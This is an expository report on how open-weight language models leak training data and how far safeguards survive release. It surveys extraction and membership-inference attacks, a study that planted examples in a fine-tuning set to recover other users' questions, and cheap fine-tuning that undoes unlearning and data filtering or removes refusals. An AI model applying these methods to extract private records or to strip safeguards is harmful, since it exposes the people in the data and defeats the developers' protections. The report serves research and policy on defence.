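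Matching by similarity also brings back the problem of false matches. Maths questions of the same type resemble each other whether or not a model has memorised any of them, and Barbero and colleagues set their threshold by inspecting examples. When they prompted OLMo 2 with a single generic marker instead of the full conversation formatting, its outputs scored 0.857 on average against their nearest training example, compared with 0.892 for the full formatting. The tenfold estimate is therefore less secure than the several verbatim cases they also found. Some of those cases came from reinforcement learning, which surprised them because that kind of training rewards a model for solving a problem and doesn't directly reward it for reproducing the question.

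To test whether the recovered data was useful, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 examples extracted from a larger version. On most of eight benchmarks, it performed about as well as a version trained on the original data. It scored slightly higher on school-level maths problems but lower on following instructions (50% against 66%). A company that distils a competitor's open model may therefore be training partly on the competitor's original data without having seen it. Depending on the licence, that data may include material that the first developer was allowed to use but not to pass on.

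Many organisations fine-tune a published model on their own records. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four open-weight models on about 5,000 specialised questions and answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. They then measured what share of the questions an outsider who saw only the model's text output could recover almost word for word. The outsider recovered 2.38% of the questions from Qwen 2.5 14B when it was fine-tuned on one set of maths problems.

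They then supposed that the outsider had also contributed a few examples to the training data, as members of the public can when a company collects its users' conversations. With 50 planted examples, about 1% of the data, the share rose to 8.84%. For Llama 3.1 8B on another dataset, it rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. The contributor can therefore obtain other people's questions, which might describe an illness or a legal problem. Filters for suspicious training data did little to help. The best one missed most of the planted examples and scored 0.378 on a measure that accounts for both missed examples and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

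These rates are low enough that any one contributor's question will probably stay hidden, but an organisation with 5,000 sensitive records could still have hundreds of them exposed. An outsider would also face fewer limits with an open release than in the experiment. Furukawa and Oprea point to earlier work by Li and colleagues, who recovered more fine-tuning data by comparing a fine-tuned model's probabilities with those of its base model. When a hospital publishes a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model, both sets of weights are public and anyone can make that comparison. Furukawa and Oprea also cite Zhang and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest supplier can prepare a base model to leak the data others later use to fine-tune it. Downloading a base model from its original publisher reduces that risk.

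### Testing whether a record was used

Extraction recovers training text, while membership inference tests only whether a record that the tester already has was in the training set. That fact alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on the files of patients at an addiction clinic, confirming that someone's file was among them reveals that the person was a patient.

The simplest tests rely on models' tendency to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. But a model may also give a high probability to predictable text, such as a standard contract clause, without having seen that copy. Stronger tests correct for this by training several comparison models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

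These tests remain weak on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that common methods barely beat guessing on the Pythia models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models of up to a billion parameters to test the strong version. It worked better than chance, but in realistic conditions it scored below 0.7, meaning that if it were shown one record from the training set and one from outside it, it would pick the right one less than 70% of the time. Running the strong version on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would mean training many models of similar size, which almost nobody can afford.

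A modestly accurate membership test is even less reliable when few of the records it checks were in the training set. Suppose a test correctly flags 20% of the records that were in the training set and wrongly flags 5% of those that were not. If a tester checks 10,000 documents and 100 of them were used in training, the test flags 20 of those and 495 others, so about 96% of the flagged documents are false positives. Researchers therefore judge these tests mainly by the share of training records they detect when the false positive rate is very low.

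Membership inference tests do better where a model has seen a small dataset several times, which is typical of fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues partly attribute the tests' poor results on large models to enormous datasets that the models see only once or a few times. Those results are therefore no reassurance to an organisation that fine-tunes a model on patient files. A developer can limit membership inference by training with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical bound on the influence of any one record.

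Extraction gives much firmer evidence of whether a model was trained on a text, provided the model has memorised it. Developers did not disclose whether they had trained Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V1 on Books3, but Cooper and colleagues concluded from high values of *p_z* that all three had been trained on at least parts of some of the same books. Such a result shows that the passage was in the training data, but it may have come from a source other than the book, as the quotations in Phi 4 illustrate.

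Liu and colleagues tried to tell whether the passages they had extracted came from a copy of the book or from the web. They searched for the longest ones in two public web collections of over 8 trillion tokens. Under exact matching, about 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were missing from both collections. When they ignored case and punctuation, only about 13% were missing. Most of the passages that at first seemed to require a copy of the book could therefore have come from the web.

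A novelist who suspects that a developer used her work can run these tests on an open-weight model, with some technical help. If *p_z* is high for a long passage that appears only in her book, she has strong evidence that the developer used it. A low value is very weak evidence that the developer did not, because most models do not memorise most of the books they train on.

### What openness changes

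The experiments on GPT-4o and Gemini show that closed models leak too. The main differences are how much it costs an outsider to search for training data and what the developer can do afterwards. One pass through an open-weight model can show that it has a 0.1% chance of generating a given passage (*p_z*). A customer of a closed service that returns only text would have to pay for about 1,000 requests to see that passage once, and the provider could notice the pattern.

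Closed providers can also check an output before the customer sees it. Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with the title of the book in place of text that its filter detected. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to this filter. Open weights come without such a filter, and a user who wants to extract text has no reason to add one. That user also controls the formatting of the prompt. In a closed service the provider's software adds this formatting, so the method of Barbero and colleagues does not work directly there.

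A provider that learns of a leak can add a filter the same day and replace the model later, but neither step changes the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone, ten months after its release, and those copies can still produce most of *Harry Potter*.

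## Limiting what a model can reveal before release

A developer who doesn't want an open model to reproduce private letters or whole chapters of novels has to act before publishing the weights. The developer can edit the training data, change how training uses it, or try to remove the material from the trained model. These methods differ most in how well they prevent someone from recovering the material by fine-tuning the published weights.

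### Removing duplicates

Each time training software processes a passage, it adjusts the model's weights to make that exact sequence of tokens slightly more likely. If a passage appears once among trillions of tokens, the effect is usually small, and adjustments for other text mostly cancel it. A passage that appears five hundred times produces five hundred adjustments towards the same wording. Web collections contain many such passages, including licence texts, news agency stories and famous quotations, because people copy them from site to site.

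Deduplication means deleting extra copies of text before training. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared three models of 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on a different version of C4, a large public collection of web text. One version was unchanged, one had near-identical documents removed, and one had every string of 50 tokens that occurred more than once removed. Both models trained on deduplicated data memorised less. Earlier work cited in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that models trained without repeated sequences regenerate about a tenth as much training text.

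In practice the gain from deduplication can be much smaller. The developers of the Pythia models also deduplicated their data, yet *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found only slightly less extractable text in the models trained on it, and attributed the small difference to deduplication that was too coarse. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that removing near-identical documents from C4 took out only about 3% of the training examples. A paragraph of *Harry Potter* quoted on a thousand different fan pages would probably survive that method, because the pages differ. Deleting repeated strings would remove the paragraph, but it also leaves gaps in the documents.

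Deduplication also does not remove sensitive text that appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warned that deduplication is not a sufficient way to remove bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a guarantee about each record, including one that appears only once. Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one record. Training involves random choices, so either set could lead to many different models. Let *S* be any group of possible models, for example all those that correctly complete the sentence "Maria's phone number is". A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every *S*:

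P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the factor *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could affect the model, so it would learn nothing.

With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If training without Maria's record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that completes the sentence correctly, training with her record has at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance, plus δ. The same limit applies to membership inference. A tester who wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training set can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those in it.

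This guarantee suits open models because it holds no matter what an attacker does, even with the weights, unlimited computing power and methods that nobody has invented yet. Fine-tuning the published model on other data cannot weaken the guarantee, because the fine-tuned weights can't contain more about Maria's record than the published ones did.

To achieve this, developers change the basic step of training. Ordinary training software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions on the batch. Private training computes a separate gradient *g* for each example and clips it. If the length of *g* exceeds a limit *C*, the software multiplies *g* by *C* divided by that length, so no example contributes a gradient longer than *C*. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to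 *C*, and divides by the size of the batch. A separate program tracks how much of the total ε, known as the privacy budget, the updates have used, and the developer plans the training to end within that budget.

The amount of noise does not depend on batch size, so in a larger batch it obscures less of what the examples have in common. Private training therefore uses large batches, which take a lot of computing power. Google trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, using 2,048 of its own processors, 100,000 updates and batches averaging about 518,000 text sequences, according to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025). The company trained it on the same 13-trillion-token collection as an earlier model, Gemma 2. Google achieved an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight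 model trained with differential privacy from the start.

Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of training text and found no memorisation, even when it accepted suffixes with up to 10% of the text changed. All the ordinary Gemma models had detectable memorisation. But VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and on some tests it did no better than OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

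| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The model's factual accuracy also suffers when it writes longer texts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B's texts on science topics averaged 50.4% for factual accuracy and VaultGemma's averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2's. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Google built VaultGemma with the older Gemma 2 recipe and limited it to shorter texts. But private training would be expected to cause some loss of rare facts, because it handles a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

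Google's guarantee also protects only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, so a long document counts as several records. The same document could also be sampled up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The ε values of several records add up, so seven copies of one sequence have a total ε of 14, and *e*^14 is about 1.2 million, which is too high to be a useful limit. The actual leakage may be far lower than this worst case, but a person whose address appears on dozens of web pages can't rely on the figure of 7.4.

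Many organisations will find it more practical to apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune someone else's model. This protects the fine-tuning records but leaves the original training data as exposed as before. A hospital that does this should count all the notes about one patient as a single record, or patients with long histories will get the weakest protection.

### Filtering the training data

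Differential privacy hides individual records but lets the model learn what many records have in common. To keep a model from learning a whole subject, the developer has to remove material on it from the training data. Developers commonly filter out personal details too. Google removed certain personal information from the training data for all the Gemma models, although the ordinary versions still memorised other text.

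Most research on how long the effects of filtering last concerns dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, measured with harmless proxy questions. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 specialist papers. Documents containing at least two of these terms were treated as suspect, and they made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The strong filter deleted all of them. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents in a shorter final phase and kept the harmless ones. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

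The filtered models scored about as well as chance on questions that did not let them compare a list of possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge. When they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

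That is still not much work for a determined attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing time if the attacker has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle, because the proxy dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

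Leaving data out of training gives little protection when the data is public, because others can fine-tune the released model on it. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded all viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good on others, and the drop was larger for larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which came from a public database, restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79. Recovery cost more for larger models, which is encouraging, but the cost was still trivial.

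Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and included each abstract in the prompt with its question. The filtered and unfiltered models all answered well. Someone who has the right document, or a search tool that finds it, can therefore get good answers from a filtered model. The filter mainly hinders people who don't know what to look for, though those are probably the people a developer most wants to stop.

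OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This doesn't really conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who deleted nearly everything their word list caught, because halving a dataset leaves most of its facts somewhere in the remaining text. The two models were also developed separately, so other differences between them could have hidden a small effect.

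Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can remove more of a subject from a model with less damage to related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They hid medical tokens from the model and ignored its predictions for them. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. It is unclear how far these results extend to subjects such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

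Filtering training data seems to work less well against toxic behavior than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure but can produce an insult from ordinary language.

### Unlearning after training

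Filtering requires the developer to decide what to leave out before paying for a training run. Unlearning is cheaper because it starts with a finished model and trains it a little further to suppress chosen material. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps it unchanged on other text. Circuit breaking works similarly.

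Such models can do very well on ordinary tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking beat filtering on multiple-choice questions, and also made models worse at using information supplied in the prompt. These models hold up less well against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that developers of unlearning methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas outside testers undo even the best methods within several hundred training steps. One step usually covers several examples, so 300 steps of 16 examples would use 4,800, which narrows the gap at the lower end but does not close it. Methods that resist fine-tuning for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

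A likely reason is that unlearning changes how the model uses stored material but leaves most of it in place, so fine-tuning only has to reverse a shallow change. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore bring back the suppressed material by accident.

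This matters for private and copyrighted text as well, because someone may be able to recover an unlearned letter without having the letter to fine-tune on. Liu and colleagues extracted text by more than 30 authors after fine-tuning on Murakami alone. Their models had been trained to behave as assistants, so the same may not hold for every unlearning method. A developer would still be unwise to publish weights on the assumption that unlearned passages are gone.

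Replacing knowledge with falsehoods has not worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues added machine-written documents containing false biology to the training data of their filtered models. This often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions, perhaps because the models learned enough vocabulary from the documents to guess better.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the suppression into the main training phase. They removed the most medical 20% of the training data, and after every 50 ordinary updates they made one update that pushed the model away from a sample of the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU,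 and 2.09 million after suppression during training.

That is a twentyfold improvement over filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.6 million words, or 0.01% of the model's training data. When the attack continued for longer, the suppressed model's results on medical questions came close to those of a model with token filtering. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology. The result is promising for a method that adds little to the cost of training, but the attack is still inexpensive.

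Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist tampering for longer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that rewriting the weights without changing the model's behaviour could erase or reverse the advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models under one type of attack. Missing information may therefore not fully explain that advantage.

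### Detachable parts

A developer could avoid the difficulty of unlearning by keeping each dataset's influence in its own part of the model. The Allen Institute for AI tried this with FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). This mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them to use for each token.

The institute first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public data. Each data owner would then take a copy, freeze the public part, and train one new expert on its own documents without sharing them. The owners would give only their experts to the institute, which would combine them. The combined model has 37 billion parameters and eight experts, including the public one. Its average benchmark score was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The seven private datasets were stand-ins, such as news,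 code and Reddit posts, so the experiment did not test the arrangement with real data owners such as hospitals or publishers.

Removing an expert removes all the influence of its data, because no other part of the model was trained on it. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its other results hardly changed.

Training data can still be extracted from an expert. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and counted a document as extracted if at least one of ten attempts came close to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained directly on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. It was 0.1% for a model that had never seen the dataset, presumably because some openings have only one obvious continuation. Shi and colleagues advise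 owners of sensitive data to train their experts with differential privacy.

Once all the experts are public, detaching one does not affect the copies people already have, but it does make a withdrawal much easier. The publisher can release a new version without that expert and avoid retraining, and a law-abiding company can delete the expert and keep the rest of its system. This works only if the parts have stayed separate. If someone has fine-tuned the whole model or distilled it into another one, some of the expert's influence may have spread beyond it.

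Detaching an expert is far more useful before release than after. An owner can keep its expert on its own server for approved users and let the institute publish the rest. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique in which a developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, then removes those weights from the public version. A single training run therefore produces both the full model and a safer one for release.

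### Open problems and who pays for them

Casper and colleagues list 16 questions that researchers would need to answer to make open models safer, arranged by stage in the life of a model:

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | How the effect of filtering varies with the type of harm; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; when harmful abilities emerge from harmless data |
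| Training methods | Unlearning that survives fine-tuning; changing particular beliefs without side effects; stopping models from using harmful material they retrieve |
| Testing | Common benchmarks for altered models; which alterations to assume in the worst case; which attacks and defences matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct a withheld part of a model; how to make divided models fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
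| Tracing | Marks that survive modification; working out the ancestry of models at scale; proving how a developer trained a model |

Among organisations that had released a model in 2025, Casper and colleagues took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads that October and read the technical report on each one's most popular model. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. IBM devoted a section of its Granite 3.3 report to it; OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences. The reports on DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5 did not mention it. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. None of the ten described staged release, ways to trace copies or training designed to resist tampering.

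The survey measures how much developers wrote, so a company may have done more than it reported, and a long section may describe weak work. It also predates the models of 2026. These limits do not easily explain the lack of reporting on tampering, since most of these companies publish detailed results that make their models look capable.

Casper and colleagues think private developers have little incentive to change this. Enough effort can remove any safeguard on an open model, even one a company spent heavily on. The public gets most of the benefit, while the company pays for the work and may end up with a less capable model. Customers who run a model themselves can also choose a rival's unfiltered one. Some developers also make outside work harder because their terms don't protect researchers who test safeguards in good faith.

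Four earlier overviews, by Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, Srikumar and colleagues, François and colleagues, and the UK AI Security Institute, cover many of the same topics. All four discuss training data and resistance to tampering. François and colleagues leave out staged release, tracing and the testing of altered models.

None of the 16 problems in Casper and colleagues' agenda is about how to stop a model from reproducing training data such as a private letter or a copyrighted novel. Calls for that research appear in various technical papers and are usually narrower. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* named privacy as a subject for future work in 2021, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* called for more research on deduplication in 2023. Google's VaultGemma team wants more efficient private training and larger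 private models.

Google already checks its Gemma models for memorised text, but it tests the models as released. Casper and colleagues want developers to test models for dangerous abilities after hostile fine-tuning. A developer could combine the two approaches by fine-tuning its own model before release and then measuring how much training text the model reproduces. The developer has the training data to check against, which outsiders usually lack, and the fine-tuning would cost very little compared with the original training.

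## Restricting who receives data and weights

Developers and data owners can also limit who gets their data and model weights. Some only ask people to fill in a form before downloading. Others let approved researchers work with the data on a secure computer without giving them a copy.

### Gated downloads

Model pages on Hugging Face are open by default. If an uploader turns on access requests, anyone who wants the files must first share their username and email address with the uploader, who can add further questions, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Approval is automatic unless the uploader chooses to review requests by hand, so by default everyone who shares these details gets access.

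Meta reviews requests for its Llama models. Applicants give their details and accept the licence, and the review can take a few days, according to Meta's documentation page *Hugging Face*. Hugging Face normally lets the publisher decide who gets access. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, one user had got the model through Meta's own site but not through Hugging Face. Another user replied that Meta's staff decide on each request and had reached a different decision this time.

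Reviewers have little information for judging access requests. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, a rejected applicant for one of Meta's image models asked the company to reconsider. The applicant claimed to be an independent researcher who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. That may well be true, but someone with worse intentions could make the same claim, and Meta would have trouble telling the two apart.

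According to Hugging Face, the uploader can withdraw an approved user's access at any time. This blocks further downloads from the page but doesn't affect the copy the user already has. Only the licence discourages the user from sharing it, and Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked under such an arrangement. People can often avoid the gate altogether. When a user in the thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* complained of a long wait for access to several Llama models, someone suggested Unsloth's ungated copies.

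Gated access still gives the uploader a list of recipients to warn about a fault and a record that they accepted the terms. It works better when there are few recipients and they have something to lose, such as access to future data.

### Requests, reviews and secure workspaces

Medical researchers have long shared sensitive data under data use agreements, contracts that set out who may use the data, for what purpose and what must happen to it afterwards. Controlled-access repositories add checks before and during use. In December 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, proposed minimum standards for these repositories. The draft policy would require them to review each request before granting access, verify the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and follow a recognised security standard (NIH, 2025). NIH does not count a repository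 that only asks users to register, so a Hugging Face gate with automatic approval would not qualify.

To use NIH's controlled-access data, a researcher must submit a request that names everyone who will use the data. The agreement forbids passing the data to anyone else without NIH's written approval, and the researcher must destroy the data when the project closes.

In a stricter arrangement, researchers never receive the data and instead send their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure set of computers that holds the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Users log in with two forms of identification and work on isolated machines that outsiders cannot reach from the internet. Staff or software check every result before it leaves. Audit logs record who opened which data and when, and monitoring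 software can flag odd behaviour, such as a surge in downloads the week before someone leaves a job.

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data without names or addresses, under a contract that required them to delete it when their project ended. In 2024 it moved nearly all of these researchers to a cloud platform. They could still export their results, and nobody checked whether the exported files contained individual participants' records.

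On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records. The institutions involved said that in one case a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The charity's oversight committee reported these explanations but could not independently verify them (UK Biobank, 2026). Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

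The controls applied after the export worked fairly well. Staff matched samples from the listings to UK Biobank's records and traced them to approved projects, and UK Biobank banned the institutions involved. But an outsider had reported the problem, and UK Biobank began to review the platform's archived audit logs only after the incident. It also closed the platform to all researchers until it could check outputs, by hand at first and with software from early 2027.

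The committee expects these checks to make a repeat impossible. That seems optimistic, because it also believes the sellers altered the data before exporting it, so a checker would have to recognise disguised records. The checks also cannot cover data that researchers downloaded before 2024. The committee wants UK Biobank to confirm that researchers have deleted those copies and to audit some of them, as the contract allows. The copies are a concern because, The Next Web reported, an investigation in March had found UK Biobank data leaked dozens of times through GitHub.

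Like UK Biobank, NIH's large health and genetics programme, All of Us, lacked a firm barrier to downloads. US government auditors found significant security gaps in the programme and recommended technical measures to stop people from downloading participants' records, according to FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026). NIH agreed to the recommendations.

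### When the model counts as data

An output check that looks for tables of participants could easily miss a trained model, whose weights may hold some of the same records. NIH addressed this risk in March 2025 with *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, which classifies generative models trained on NIH's controlled-access genomic data, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". The restrictions on the data therefore extend to the weights.

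Approved researchers may still train generative models if NIH has approved that use, but they may not paste controlled-access data into public AI tools. They may share a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. A university team can therefore publish a paper about its model but cannot put the weights on Hugging Face, even with gated access.

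NIH described these rules as temporary. In May 2025 it asked, in a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, how developers could limit leaks without holding back innovation, with replies due in July. In the March notice, NIH still promised further guidance in August 2026.

The NIH rule treats a model that repeats whole records the same as one with no detectable memorisation, and it makes no exception for teams that train with differential privacy. Such an exception would be complicated because NIH would have to check each team's calculations. Relatives also share much of their DNA, so a guarantee that covers one person's record may not cover what several relatives' records reveal about that person. Nobody can recall published weights, so it is reasonable to keep the strict rule until NIH has a way to test models. Compliance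 is hard to check because a researcher can easily keep a copy of the weights after a project ends. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance with its genomic data rules more actively.

Researchers could also use a model without receiving it. NIH already allows this for imputation, which fills in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel built from many other people's genomes. Users upload their data to an approved server, which returns encrypted results and deletes the data after seven days. In the December draft, NIH asked whether approved researchers should be able to run such servers themselves, if they protect the panel from attack and a federal agency funds or operates the server. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH to explicitly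 support AI development inside controlled environments. It also warned that rigid security standards would burden institutions with few resources.

### Tiers for hazardous biological data

Genomic repositories protect the people whose data they hold. Some biologists want similar controls on data about viruses, to protect everyone else. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, according to Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The detailed proposal in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

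| Level | Examples of data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
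| BDL-4 | Measurements on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms |

The proposal covers only new data, not existing public collections. Maiwald and colleagues needed few resources to undo a protein model's filtering using sequences from a public database, so controls on those sequences would come too late. Controls on unpublished data could still keep attackers from getting what they need for fine-tuning, which would let developers release filtered models openly with less risk. Restricting a small amount of data could therefore allow more open models.

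Bloomfield and colleagues place laboratory measurements in higher levels than plain genetic sequences because they expect models to learn more about danger from measurements. That assumption may prove wrong, and they acknowledge that several existing models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the most useful data for an attacker may be in the lower levels, and the scheme would need revision. They also want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

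One proposal is to put hidden marks in data that leaves the repository. Several three-letter DNA codes can stand for the same building block of a protein, so an owner could choose among them in a pattern that identifies the recipient and leaves the protein unchanged. Such marks do not reliably survive editing, and a good scheme must also stop someone from planting a mark to frame another laboratory. Repositories could also add decoys, such as a realistic record of a protein that could never fold, and treat any access to one as a warning. For data at the highest levels, the same proposal recommends trusted research environments, which would not let users export the weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data.

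NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same approach to finished tools, basing access on a tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. Researchers may soon face too many separate schemes. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) argues that US agencies already have incompatible data use agreements and should replace them with a single tiered framework.

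### Staged release

A developer might begin a staged release with selected testers, as the Apertus team did, then offer the model through an API and finally let anyone download the weights. At the API stage, the developer can still monitor use and block users, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, but it loses that control once the weights are public.

The developer can also let users fine-tune the model on its servers. A closed provider would normally block harmful training data, but Casper and colleagues think a developer planning an open release should usually accept it, to see what people will do once they have the weights. They reason that malicious users would then have little incentive to disguise their data. But a criminal who expects the weights to be public in two months may wait to avoid being monitored, so a trial with little misuse is only weak evidence that the full release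 will be safe.

### Splitting, locking and encrypting a model

Casper and colleagues discuss three technical ways to give people part of what an open release would give them.

A developer can split a model between the user's computer and a server. Language models process text through a stack of layers that each pass their results to the next. The developer might publish the first and last layers and keep the middle ones. The user's computer runs the first layers and sends the results to the server, which runs the middle layers and sends back its own results for the last layers to finish. The middle layers' weights stay on the server, but the user can see everything that goes into and comes out of those layers. With enough pairs of inputs and outputs, an attacker can try to calculate the missing weights or train a substitute that behaves the same way.

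When the hidden part of a model is small, attackers can rebuild it easily. Researchers do not know how quickly the difficulty of rebuilding it grows with the size of the model or the share that is hidden. Most work on splitting models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices or keeping users' inputs private.

Splitting the model also slows it down, because the two computers must communicate for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, communication adds 25 seconds to the computing time of a 500-token answer. Hiding a larger part of the model does not add exchanges, but it requires the developer's server to do more of the computing.

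Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure processors. In one possible design, the developer distributes encrypted weights and only approved chips hold the key, so users never see the weights in readable form. An attacker who extracted the key or the readable weights from just one chip could then run the model anywhere. An attacker could also distil the model from its outputs without breaking into a chip. Users need specialised hardware, which may be too expensive for smaller developers, and someone has to keep the system working as new models and chips appear. Casper and colleagues expect locking to help only in niche cases.

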